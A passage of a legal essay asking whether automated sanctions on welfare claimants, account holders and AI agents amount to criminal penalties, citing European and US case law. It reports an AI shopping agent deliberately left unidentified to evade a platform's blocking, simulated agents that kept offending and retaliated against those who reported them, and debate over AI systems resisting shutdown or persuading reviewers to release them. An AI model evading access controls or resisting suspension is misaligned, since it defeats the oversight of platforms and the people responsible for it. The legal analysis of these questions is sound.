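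A better dividing line might be whether the cut continues after the claimant complies. An agency that resumes payment as soon as someone attends the appointment is enforcing a condition of the benefit. But if it withholds payment for a fixed month whatever the claimant does next, the cut works like a fine collected in advance. British sanctions can take the full standard allowance for between a week and six months, and the fixed part of that period looks punitive. This distinction would fit the Court's case law at least as well as the present one, though the Court has not adopted it.

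### Who had to prove what in three failed schemes?

The most damaging automated fraud schemes did much of their harm through repayment demands, which ordinarily fall outside the Convention's criminal limb. Two of the three best-known schemes were in countries the Convention does not bind. The schemes still help show where the guarantees would have made a difference.

From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax administration, which pays childcare benefits, wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 parents as fraudsters. The number of recognised victims later rose well above that. De Winter (2025) recalls that Dutch enforcement at the time was based on the belief that every benefit recipient was a potential fraudster. From 2013 the administration used a self-learning risk model to select applications for checks, and the model treated lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials then made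 the decisions, often without telling parents what was wrong with their paperwork.

The parents had to prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. If a small amount or a document was missing, the administration reclaimed the entire year's benefit, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The administration could also attribute a parent's debt to intent or gross negligence, which ruled out an affordable payment plan. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and parents who qualified as victims could receive at least €30,000.

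Michigan's unemployment agency automated more of the process. Its system, MiDAS, went live in October 2013 and looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. It sometimes spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, which made it look as if they had worked while claiming benefits. The system sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and gave them ten days to reply. If they did not answer, or gave an answer the system did not accept, it recorded fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back with interest and a penalty of four times the amount.

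Fraud under Michigan law required an intentional falsehood, so the agency should have had to prove intent. Instead, claimants had to prove their honesty, and many first heard of the accusation when the state took their wages or tax refunds. The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that the system had made without human involvement and found 93 per cent of them wrong. Human involvement helped, but 44 per cent of the roughly 31,000 findings in which staff had played some part were still wrong. Michigan's Supreme Court allowed the victims to sue for damages in 2022, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

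Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to November 2019. The welfare agency took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it evenly over 26 fortnights. Entitlement depended on what people had earned in each fortnight, so anyone with irregular work could appear to have been overpaid. The agency asked these people to correct the figures, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they did not, it treated the average as their actual income and could add a 10 per cent penalty.

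The agency had effectively asked people to disprove debts for which it had no evidence. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that averages alone could not establish a debt or justify the penalty. In 2021 a judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel".

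If these agencies had been subject to the Engel criteria, the Michigan penalty would almost certainly have counted as criminal, because at four times the debt it far exceeded compensation. Robodebt's 10 per cent penalty would have had a good chance of counting too, because the Court does not require a penalty to be large. The debts themselves would have remained civil, so an Australian who received only a debt would have had weaker rights than one who also received a penalty, even though the same false calculation produced both debts.

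The Dutch scheme is the most troubling case for the Engel test. Parents who had not paid their full share were legally entitled to nothing, so the administration reclaimed exactly what it had overpaid. But in effect a family lost a year's benefit because of a small shortfall, which has little to do with compensation. A legislature can thus put a penalty inside an entitlement rule, where a court that looks only for surcharges will miss it. The administration also accused parents of fault by labelling their conduct as intent or gross negligence, without the proof it would have needed to fine them.

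None of the schemes would have met Hamuľáková and Horvat's main condition, because each treated a discrepancy or a missing document as an established breach.

### Why the SyRI ruling was about privacy

A claimant who could see the risk score might challenge it before the agency acted. The best-known European ruling on that stage did not concern the right to a fair trial.

SyRI was a Dutch system for finding benefit and tax fraud. Public bodies pooled data such as income, debts, family relationships and water and energy use, and software reported people whose records suggested an increased risk of fraud. As Hamuľáková and Horvat note, it covered whole low-income neighbourhoods without prior suspicion of the residents. Civil society groups, a trade union and two writers sued the state. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8 of the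 Convention, the right to respect for private life.

The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but objected that nobody outside the government could check how SyRI worked. The state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, and it did not automatically tell people when the system had processed their data or reported them. Without that information, the judges could not conclude that the law struck a fair balance between fraud control and privacy. They were also concerned about discrimination against poorer areas. Because they had found this breach, they did not need to decide the claimants' other objections.

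Privacy suited the case better than Article 6 for reasons that apply to most scoring systems. The claimants challenged the legislation itself, not a decision against a particular person. A risk report led at most to an investigation, and no authority had yet decided anyone's rights or accused anyone of an offence. But the judges found that a report significantly affected a person's private life, which was enough under Article 8. Privacy law also protected the residents whom SyRI had analysed but never reported, who would have had no trial to challenge.

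The ruling stopped the system but gave nobody a right to answer an accusation. Hamuľáková and Horvat still connect SyRI with Article 6, because opaque systems threaten equality of arms, the principle that neither side should be at a serious disadvantage in presenting its case. *The high score nobody wants*, Spijkstra's chapter in Instituut Gak's *The right to social security towards a new dawn* (2025), develops the same argument with cases from Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands. Claimants who cannot see how an algorithm works cannot tell whether it is biased, so they cannot argue bias when they contest a sanction. Article 6 becomes useful at that stage if the court insists on disclosure.

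### Banks, shared fraud registers and credit scores

A bank that flags a customer is not bringing a criminal charge, because it is a private company and any report it sends to the authorities only starts their inquiries. The flagged customer may know even less than a welfare claimant, since anti-money-laundering laws can prohibit a bank from telling customers that it has reported them.

Shared registers extend the effect of a fraud flag beyond the company that made it. In the United Kingdom, banks and other companies can record suspected fraud with Cifas, a fraud-prevention organisation. A marker can stay on a person's record for six years, and other members see it when the person applies for an account or a loan. Cifas doesn't require a conviction, but the company must have enough evidence to report the matter to the police with confidence. Dutch banks have a similar register, with entries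 for up to eight years. Dutch courts treat an entry for fraud as information about a criminal offence and require facts that go beyond a reasonable suspicion. They have thus raised the standard of proof for a private accusation without calling it a criminal charge. Similar problems arise when online platforms dismiss workers over fraud scores.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to these private decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. The regulation's preamble mentions fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as a purpose national law may authorise. When a decision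 is based on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

Companies that only calculate scores long argued that Article 22 did not apply to them because someone else made the decision. In Case C-634/21, decided on 7 December 2023, a lender had refused a German a loan after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA refused to explain in detail how it had calculated the score and maintained that it only supplied information to the lender.

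The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed. It held that calculating the score is an automated decision if a third party that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the lender would be responsible for the decision without knowing how the score was calculated, and the agency that knew would owe the person nothing under Article 22.

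The same reasoning applies to a company that sells fraud scores to banks, if the banks routinely refuse whoever scores badly. It probably applies to a public agency's own risk model when officials follow it almost automatically. The case would be weaker if officials sometimes overruled the score after a real examination, but the judgment does not specify how often they would have to do so. As in *Deweer* and *Eckle*, the judges looked beyond the formal decision to the point at which someone's position really changed. Unlike the test in those two cases, Article 22 does not require an accusation, so it covers people judged to be poor credit risks as well as suspected fraudsters.

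In SCHUFA, the EU Court also settled a debate, described by Hamuľáková and Horvat, over whether Article 22 prohibits such decisions in general or only gives people a right to object. The Court read it as a prohibition in principle. In February 2025 it ruled on the related dispute about explanations, in the case of an Austrian who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. It held that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to their data. If the company claims that this would reveal a trade secret, a data protection authority or a court has to weigh the two interests.

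These rights give a customer whom a bank suspects of fraud the reasons, a human reader and a chance to reply, which is much of what a defendant would need to answer a charge. But Article 22 does not expressly place the burden of proof on the bank. An employee can read the customer's explanation of why a payment was innocent and still keep the flag because some doubt remains. In a criminal case, that doubt would count in the customer's favour.

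## Who is protected when the target is an AI agent?

A customer whom a bank wrongly suspects can at least object in person. When a service restricts an AI agent, the target is software that cannot object on its own behalf. The loss falls on the principal, whom nobody may have accused of anything. How large that loss is depends on the measure:

| Measure | What the service does | What the principal loses |
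|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Caps how often the agent can act | Speed |
| Blocked access | Refuses requests it recognises as the agent's | That agent, on that service |
| Revoked credentials | Cancels the login or digital key the agent uses | The agent's access, until someone issues a new key |
| Quarantine | Isolates the agent until someone repairs or reviews it | The agent's work in the meantime |
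| Ban | Excludes the agent for good, sometimes with its owner's account | Anything from one tool to the whole account |
| Forfeited deposit | Keeps money that the owner or provider put down as security | Money |

### Amazon and the shopping agents

The main court case so far is about blocked access. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon for the user. Comet runs on the user's computer. The Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions.

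Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that it did not want such agents in its store. Browsers normally send websites a line of text identifying themselves, but Perplexity chose not to identify the Assistant there, which made the agent harder to block. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and California's equivalent. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that threatened its advertising, according to *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Jones Day.

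In March 2026 a district judge granted Amazon an injunction after finding strong evidence that Perplexity's Assistant entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the injunction on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The hacking law punishes "whoever" enters a computer without authorisation, which covers people and companies but not software. The court therefore had to decide which person had entered Amazon's computers, and it concluded that the user had, because Perplexity's servers never connect to Amazon's.

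MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September. Later that month, Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its store and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon alleged that Perplexity's own servers contradicted something it had told the appeals court.

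The ruling does not give agents or their users a right to enter. Rijo (2026) points out in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Amazon can still set rules for agents in its terms of service. The court's reasoning helped users here because Amazon was suing Perplexity. But the hacking law is mainly a criminal statute, and if the user is the one who enters, the user may be at risk when a service has clearly forbidden entry.

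Unlike a ban on a person, the block on Muse affects every Muse user who shops at Amazon, however they have behaved, just as a museum's rule against large bags affects every visitor. Such a rule may be unfair or anticompetitive, but it is not an accusation against anyone.

### Seized coins and a seized aircraft

European human rights law would treat the agent much as the American judges did. Article 6 protects people and organisations, so an agent cannot face a criminal charge, and any claim has to rest on the measure's effect on its principal. The European Court of Human Rights has dealt with a similar problem in customs cases, where officials seize goods and the owner complains.

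*AGOSI v. the United Kingdom* (1986) concerned a German company, AGOSI, that sold gold coins to two men whose cheque bounced. Under the contract, AGOSI owned the coins until it was paid. The men tried to smuggle them into Britain, but customs officers found the coins and the authorities refused to give them back. AGOSI, which had not taken part in the smuggling, argued that the forfeiture punished an innocent owner.

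The Court held that AGOSI had not faced a criminal charge, because the authorities had prosecuted other people and the damage to AGOSI's property did not amount to an accusation against the company. But the Court also examined the case under the Convention's protection of property. It held that the procedure had to take reasonable account of how careful the owner had been and give the owner a fair chance to put its case. AGOSI lost because it could have asked the British courts to review the refusal.

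*Air Canada v. the United Kingdom* (1995) is a closer match for an AI agent because the airline, unlike AGOSI, was still operating the seized property. In 1987, customs officers found 331 kilograms of cannabis in a container on one of its planes. A few days later they seized the plane and released it the same day for a payment of £50,000. The airline had a record of security lapses, and customs had warned airlines that it might do this.

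The Court again found no criminal charge, noting that no criminal court was involved and that nobody had threatened to prosecute the airline if it refused to pay. It distinguished *Deweer*, in which a Belgian butcher had paid to avoid prosecution. The decision was five to four. The majority's position is hard to reconcile with *Öztürk*, because a payment meant to make an airline more careful is a deterrent.

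The Court took a stricter view of confiscation in *G.I.E.M. and Others v. Italy* (2018). Italian courts had confiscated land over unlawful building, including land owned by companies that were not parties to the criminal trials. The Grand Chamber treated the confiscation as a penalty and held that the state could not punish companies that had no chance to defend themselves. A state therefore cannot always avoid the criminal guarantees by calling a measure an action against a thing.

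### When a restriction becomes a penalty on the owner

Suppose a tax authority lets AI agents file returns, and a small firm's agent submits the same return several hundred times. Unlike Amazon, the authority has to comply with the Convention.

If the authority slows the agent down or cancels its key, the firm can repair the agent or file the return by hand. A court would almost certainly see this as a measure against the tool, even if the notice accused the agent of "abuse". That changes if the authority refuses every agent the firm uses for the next two years, including a replacement that works properly, because it is then acting on a judgment about the firm rather than a fault in the tool.

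The same applies if the authority closes the firm's own account. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a private company, X, whose head of product threatened to ban users who experimented with automated access. Such a ban targets the person for using the tool, and it raises the same issues of punishment and prevention as any other account ban.

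Deposits are the hardest of these measures to classify. The authority is recovering a loss if it keeps only what the duplicate returns cost it, but if it keeps the whole deposit whatever the damage, the firm has in effect paid a fine. After *Hüseyin Turan*, even a modest fine can be criminal. The authority has a good reply in *Internationale Handelsgesellschaft* (1970), where a German exporter forfeited part of a deposit because it had not exported all the maize meal covered by its licence. The EU's Court of Justice held that this was not a penal sanction, because the deposit only guaranteed an undertaking the company had accepted voluntarily.

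That reasoning suits a deposit that secures a specific promise, such as exporting a certain quantity. It works much less well when the authority can take the deposit for any "misuse", because somebody first has to decide whether misuse occurred and who was at fault. The choice to post the deposit also means little if the authority offers no other way to file.

*AGOSI* gives the owner some protection even if the measure counts as civil. The owner should be able to show that it chose a reputable agent, limited what the agent could do and reacted to warnings. An automatic penalty that ignores this care is therefore open to challenge under the Convention. A deposit is clearly property, but a court might not treat mere permission to use an agent in the same way.

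### An experiment in punishing agents

Whether a sanction on an agent is really aimed at its owner depends partly on whether the agent can respond to it. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tested this in a simulated town of ten AI agents, all running the same Grok model. Each agent took one turn per simulated hour, in which it could talk, work, vote or commit one of four crimes: punching, intimidation, theft or arson. The town reconstructed an earlier simulation in which nobody punished crime and a population of Grok agents died out within four days.

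In the new version, victims and witnesses could report a crime, and a proven report brought an immediate sanction. The researchers compared two kinds of proof. With ordinary witnesses, reports succeeded at the rate at which police in New South Wales clear up the same offence, such as 30 per cent for a punch. With a digitally signed record of every action, any report of a real crime succeeded. At first, agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime, and they reported only about a tenth of the crimes. For the next study, the researchers let them report from anywhere and ran each version five times for two simulated days.

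Witnesses proved 21 of 50 reports, while the signed record, which was better evidence, proved 36 of 39. The other three matched no crime. But better evidence had no visible effect on the worst offender, an agent called Anchor, which committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. When a sanctioned agent committed another crime, half the time it did so within about an hour, by its next turn. Agents also committed 32 crimes against those who had reported them.

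Anchor's instructions to "manufacture productive conflict" explain much of this. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more conflict rather than as a drawback. The sanction changed its score but not its instructions.

The experiment does not prove that agents cannot be deterred, however. By the study's rough estimate, an act of intimidation earned an agent 80 points of influence, which raised its pay, and an agent lost 210 points when a report was proven. But victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes, so even with perfect proof the expected loss was around 69 points. Since that was less than the gain, an agent that calculated carefully would also have kept offending. The other nine agents committed 11 crimes under the signed record, against 28 with witnesses. Their prompt also described a reported crime as "always proven", so the announcement may have mattered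 as much as the proof. The study used one model and short runs, and had one dominant offender.

Blocking the crimes worked better than punishing them, and it required no theory of what an agent wants or fears. When the software blocked all four crime tools, the agents made 124 attempts across eight runs, 109 of them by Anchor, but committed no crimes.

The result supports a legal conclusion that the researchers do not draw. If an agent ignores sanctions, they can deter only its owner, who can rewrite its instructions or switch it off. An authority that defends a measure against such an agent as a deterrent is therefore admitting that it aims to deter the owner. Under the Engel criteria, that purpose counts towards treating the measure as a penalty on the owner. A block that only stops harmful actions does not depend on deterring the owner.

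In the last study in the series, which concerned evidence, the researchers divided the agents among three organisations, one of which ran the platform, held the only log and judged all reports. When they programmed that organisation to cheat, it hid 71 crimes by its own side and upheld none of the 42 complaints, and all 55 of its false accusations against innocent agents succeeded. When each organisation checked a shared record for itself, none of the 55 succeeded. The outcome largely followed from the study's design, and two of the three researchers had developed the record system. Even so, the study illustrates the position of a principal who wants to contest a block when the only evidence is the platform's log.

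### Deterrence for operators, containment for agents

Johnson's *Deliberative Curation* (2026) builds the split between agent and owner into the sanctions of a protocol for AI agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base. Johnson observes that many agents keep no memory between sessions, so an agent may not know it was sanctioned yesterday. The system therefore has to enforce each sanction technically.

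Violations lead to warnings, then rate limits, suspended privileges and finally bans. Johnson expects these steps to deter agents that remember them and operators who pay attention. In other cases they only contain the damage. At the higher levels the system notifies the agent's operator, who can pause the agent and fix the problem.

The protocol also tries to separate broken agents from hostile ones. It treats random errors, such as duplicate submissions, as signs of a fault, and errors that consistently favour bad content as signs of intent. A faulty agent goes into quarantine, where its votes carry less weight and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue, but the episode does not count towards a ban. If nobody repairs the agent in time, the ordinary sanctions apply. The sanction is then for the operator's neglect, for which a person can be held responsible.

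Notice is the weak part of the scheme. Johnson holds that ignorance of one's sanction status is no defence, and expects agents and operators to check it themselves. That is reasonable for a company with engineers, but an ordinary person whose shopping agent has collected several warnings probably won't check, and may find out only when the system bans the agent. There is also no evidence yet of how well the sanctions work, because they were never used in Johnson's simulation of 100 agents.

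### Should users have a right to send an agent?

If the principal is the one who needs protection, the law could start from what the principal is allowed to do. Pattison and colleagues propose that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. They compare the agent to a browser, which a website does not get to choose for its visitors, and to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient, where blocking the relative means overriding the patient.

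Two further principles limit this one. Platforms should disclose how they treat agents, and agents should identify themselves and the person who authorised them. Where people may visit a site anonymously, an agent could show that it has authorisation without naming that person. Restrictions would have to address a concrete risk, supported by evidence, in the least restrictive way that works. Valid grounds would include server load, fraud, privacy, unlawful conduct and, exceptionally, the wish to keep a support group human, but not protecting a company from competition.

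In the Amazon case, these rules would require Perplexity to identify the Assistant, and Amazon could then block it only for a reason other than competition with its own agents.

Platforms already object that agents cost them money. According to the paper, some say that an agent answering a single query can generate twenty times as much traffic as a person, and agents do not look at advertisements. Pattison and colleagues reply that the law lets people use ad blockers and that new forms of payment are emerging. Their argument about benefit is less convincing. A platform may forbid a customer to share a login with a friend, because the friend might otherwise have paid. Pattison and colleagues say that agents gain nothing privately from such access. That is true of the software, but the company behind it earns money from the service and may also receive data from its users' accounts.

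In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) make the right to send an agent to a platform conditional. They model three arrangements between a user, the company that provides the agent and a platform. If the platform can veto agents at will, users and providers spend less on developing them, since the platform could block an agent after the money is spent. If users can send any agent they like, providers neglect risks that fall on others. Under "certified delegation", agents that meet a published risk standard get protected access, and the platform can still refuse the rest.

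In Zhang and Xu's simulations, the platform's veto reduced investment in agents in all 14 versions of the model, and certification did better than both alternatives in 13. They chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the results show that the argument is consistent but do not estimate how well such a system would work.

A platform that suspends a certified agent in an emergency must set a time limit and log its technical reasons. If the platform's claim is disputed or the problem can be fixed, there should be notice, a chance to repair the agent, an appeal and a way to regain the certificate. High-risk providers might have to post a bond or take out insurance, and platforms might be liable for arbitrarily excluding a certified agent.

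In practice the provider would usually exercise these rights, although the user may lose more. A provider with a million customers can easily ignore one wrongful suspension, so the user should be able to appeal as well. Certification would also help answer the question in *AGOSI*, because choosing a certified agent is evidence that the owner took care.

### What if the agent itself had rights?

All of these proposals protect people. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, ask what the law should do if a future AI system counted as a person. They do not think any current system qualifies, and they take no position on whether anyone should build one that does. They suggest demanding criteria, including moral reasoning, autonomy, a persistent identity and the ability to keep promises. Consciousness may also be necessary.

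Alexander and Simon consider AI systems that are natural persons, as human beings are. A state can also create legal persons, such as companies, but these raise no special problem here because the state can dissolve them. An AI system that was a natural person would have something like a right to life. They argue that a mandatory off-switch would still be lawful, because switching a system off differs from deleting it. If its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and its current state are saved, it can resume where it stopped. Suspension therefore restricts its liberty, and states may restrict people's liberty through quarantine or psychiatric care if they follow a fair procedure.

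They describe one procedure for a system that looks dangerous and another for a system that has already done serious harm:

- In the preventive procedure, a trusted monitoring system that is not itself a person quarantines the suspect at once. A board of humans and AI persons then decides whether to restore it. Because the suspended system is unconscious, a representative argues for it. Reviews follow at regular intervals, and the government may have to justify each extension.
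- In the procedure after serious harm, the quarantine leads to a trial with a higher burden of proof, because the punishment could include permanent alteration or deletion.

The system stops at once in both cases, and how much proof is needed depends on whether the final measure can be undone. The same scale would suit human users, with more proof needed to delete someone's messages than to lock their account for a day. Alexander and Simon recognise that a suspension nobody reviews amounts to deletion. They also expect predicting danger to be the most controversial part of their scheme.

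They also argue that guaranteeing an AI system will be switched on again may improve safety, since a system that expects to resume has less reason to resist being stopped. That is plausible for a system that considers its own survival and trusts the promise, but nobody can test it on such a system yet.

### The case against personhood

Many people who work on AI oppose any such status. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark have all warned that rights would make it harder to shut down a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon answer part of this objection by showing that existing law allows a quick suspension. But they accept that their regime would make it legally difficult to delete a suspended system, and that each stored system would still pose some risk. Anyone who thinks a dangerous system might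 escape, or persuade the review board to release it, will see the difficulty of deletion as the regime's main defect.

The objection about responsibility bears more directly on sanctions. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons" liable for the damage they cause. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued the same year that such persons could shield the people behind them from liability. An agent has only the money someone gives it, so a fine falls either on its funder or on nobody. Companies are artificial persons too, but they have owners and managers who dislike losing money and can change what the company does. The simulated town supports this worry, since Anchor received 54 sanctions and whoever wrote its instructions received none.

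It is also unclear who the defendant would be. One AI model can run as thousands of simultaneous copies, and each copy may end when its conversation does. A court would have to decide whether it was trying the model, one copy or the character the copy had adopted. Alexander and Simon acknowledge the problem and require a persistent identity, which may be easier to establish for a robot with its own memory than for a chatbot.

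Other critics, such as Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk, think the debate diverts attention from human welfare. Many people who lose an account today cannot get a person to read their appeal, and a review board for software would compete with those appeals for money and trained staff.

Supporters reasonably reply that if a system really could suffer, reason morally and keep its word, the cost of hearings would be a poor excuse for destroying it without one. Alexander and Simon also argue that conflict tends to follow when the law denies a group a status that the group and many others believe it has. Their criteria would still exclude an agent like Anchor. Several American states have enacted or proposed laws that deny AI systems personhood outright. These laws clarify who is responsible for today's agents, but they would also deny personhood to a future system that met all of Alexander and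 Simon's criteria.

The critics have the better argument about the agents that services now block and ban, because a human being or a company stands behind each one and can answer for it. Recognising an agent as a person would not settle its principal's claim. If a service quarantined a firm's bookkeeping agent, the firm would lose its bookkeeper while a board considered the agent's rights, and the firm and the agent might well blame each other for what happened. The firm would therefore need its own hearing.

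## Would a different test sort these measures better?

A firm that has lost its agent, a claimant who has lost a benefit and a user who has lost an account may all deserve a hearing, yet most of them fall outside the criminal limb of Article 6. American courts use several tests, each tied to a different constitutional right. They use one to decide whether a measure that the law calls civil is really a criminal punishment, and another to decide whether someone facing a money penalty can have a jury. Under the due process test, judges weigh the burden of a procedure against the mistakes it would prevent, whether or not the measure is a punishment. None of these tests would apply to a company like Google any better than the Engel criteria do, because the rights behind them bind only governments.

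### Seven signs of a hidden punishment

Francisco Mendoza-Martinez, an American citizen by birth, went to Mexico in 1942 to avoid the draft. He returned in 1946, pleaded guilty and spent about a year in prison. Years later the government tried to deport him as a foreigner under a law that automatically stripped nationality from anyone who stayed abroad in wartime to avoid military service. No court or agency had to decide anything first, so the case is a good starting point for thinking about automated enforcement.

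In the Supreme Court's *Kennedy v. Mendoza-Martinez* (1963), the majority held that this loss of nationality was a punishment. The government therefore owed him criminal safeguards beforehand, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mendoza-Martinez v. Mackey* lists as notice, the right to confront witnesses, a jury trial and a lawyer. The majority found clear evidence that Congress had meant to punish, but it also set out seven considerations for less obvious cases:

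- The sanction imposes an affirmative disability or restraint.
- People have historically regarded it as a punishment.
- It applies only after a finding of scienter, meaning guilty knowledge or intent.
- It promotes retribution and deterrence, the traditional aims of punishment.
- The conduct is already a crime.
- The sanction has a plausible purpose other than punishment, which counts against calling it penal.
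- It looks excessive in relation to that other purpose.

The last item has no direct counterpart in the Engel criteria. It would help a user who also loses access to years of family photographs when an authority bans them for threats.

In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), the Court made the list much harder to use. A banking regulator had accused John Hudson and two colleagues of arranging unlawful loans at two Oklahoma banks. They agreed to pay between $12,500 and $16,500 each and to stay out of banking. When prosecutors later charged them over the same loans, the men argued that the government was punishing them twice.

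The justices first asked whether Congress had meant the penalties to be civil. If so, only the "clearest proof" of a punitive purpose or effect could override that label, and they did not find it. Neither fines nor exclusion from an industry had historically counted as punishment, and a ban from banking was nothing like prison. The penalties did deter, but the Court thought civil penalties generally do.

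Öztürk would almost certainly have lost under the *Hudson* test, because Germany had classified his traffic fine as regulatory and courts applying *Hudson* nearly always follow the label.

### A jury for civil penalties

The Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy* (2024) gave some protection to people facing heavy civil fines. The Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, had accused the fund manager George Jarkesy and his firm of misleading investors, for instance about who audited the funds. Instead of suing in court, the SEC heard the case itself and ordered them to pay $300,000. A court could review the order, but it had to accept the SEC's findings of fact if the record contained enough evidence for them.

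Six of the nine justices held that the Seventh Amendment, which preserves the right to a jury in many civil cases, entitled Jarkesy to one. The accusation closely resembled ordinary fraud, which juries have always heard, but the purpose of the payment mattered most. A penalty meant to punish or deter usually brings the right to a jury, unlike money that only restores the previous position. Deterrence was not enough to make the bankers' penalties criminal in *Hudson*, but here it was enough to require a civil jury. Jarkesy would also get the ordinary rules of evidence and a judge independent of the SEC, but not the criminal standard of proof.

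*Jarkesy* contains a large exception for "public rights", matters that officials may decide without a jury. These include tax collection, immigration and public benefits, so taxpayers and welfare claimants, who are among the main targets of automated fraud systems, may gain little from the ruling. The Seventh Amendment also doesn't bind the states, so it would not have helped Michigan's claimants against a penalty of four times their supposed debt.

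The clearest limit so far comes from the Supreme Court's *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026). The Federal Communications Commission had ordered AT&T and Verizon to pay about $57 million and $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. But these orders create no duty to pay. If a company refuses, the Justice Department has to sue, and a jury hears the whole case from the beginning. Until then, no interest accrues, and the Commission may not use the unpaid order against the company in other proceedings. Eight justices found this compatible with the Seventh Amendment.

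By that reasoning, software could send out the first accusation without a jury, as long as nothing happens to the recipient until the government has proved its case. An agency that stops a benefit on the day of the fraud flag acts before proving its case. The companies also complained that even an unenforced order could damage their reputation, but the Court gave that little weight. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) notes that the Justice Department may choose never to sue. An accused company that wants a jury to clear its name may therefore never get one.

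Some lower courts had read *Jarkesy* much more broadly, and one set aside an order that only told a tax company to stop advertising its services as free. Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* reads the 2026 ruling as a sign that the justices want to contain such decisions, though its author works for an organisation that represented supporters of the FCC in the case.

The Supreme Court is now considering the scope of the public-rights exception. The Labor Department fined Sun Valley Orchards, a New Jersey farm, half a million dollars over its treatment of temporary foreign workers, including unsafe drinking water. An appeals court held that these claims belong in the ordinary federal courts. The justices seemed divided at the hearing on 10 November 2026, according to NPR's *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine for law violations* (2026). The government's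 lawyer said that always having to go to court would be "catastrophic" because agencies with limited resources would leave many violations unpunished. The docket for *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards, LLC* (2026) showed no decision by 21 November.

### Weighing the risk of a mistake

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) is the leading case on what constitutional due process requires of officials. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 officials consulted his doctor and a psychiatrist, told him in writing that his disability had ended, and invited him to reply. He disagreed by letter, and they stopped the payments. He could get a full hearing only after that.

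The Court weighed Eldridge's interest in the benefit, the risk that the existing procedure would deprive him of it by mistake, and the probable value of any additional safeguard. It balanced these against the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of further procedure. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it had required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, because the recipients had nothing else to live on. The Court ruled against Eldridge because disability benefits did not depend on poverty and the decision to stop them rested mostly on medical reports, not on whether the claimant seemed honest.

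The case also shows how much an error rate depends on which decisions are counted. The parties' figures ranged from 3.3 per cent overall to 58.6 per cent when counting only the reconsidered decisions that claimants appealed.

The *Mathews* test also has a threshold, because due process protects only life, liberty and property. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police had sent shops a list of "active shoplifters" that included a man's photograph, though no court had convicted him. The justices held that damage to his reputation alone did not entitle him to any procedure. A fraud flag that nobody has yet acted on would probably fall short of the threshold for the same reason.

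### Three measures under three tests

Suppose three public bodies act. The first runs a social network with Meta's rules and permanently bans a user after a series of strikes, each based on a classifier's output. The second is a welfare agency whose software flags a claimant as a probable fraudster, and it stops all payments that day while it investigates. The third is a tax authority that cancels the digital key of a firm's AI agent after the agent files the same return several hundred times, though the firm can still file by hand. The law calls all three measures administrative.

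| Measure | Engel | Mendoza-Martinez, after Hudson | Mathews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike-based account ban | Uncertain, with permanence as the user's best argument | Not criminal | A real chance to contest the strikes before the ban becomes permanent |
| Benefit stop after a fraud flag | Probably civil while no penalty is in prospect | Not criminal | Disclosure of the evidence and a hearing before payments stop |
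| Agent block | Not criminal | Not criminal | At most, reasons and a way to get a new key |

The American punishment test classifies none of the three measures as punishment, so it doesn't sort them. The banned user has the strongest case, since the ban deters, some of the forbidden posts are crimes, and permanence looks excessive when the strikes themselves expire after a year. But the authority can point to public safety, the strikes require no finding of intent, and nothing about the ban resembles prison, so the case falls far short of the "clearest proof" the test requires. An American user would do better to argue that the ban violated their freedom of speech.

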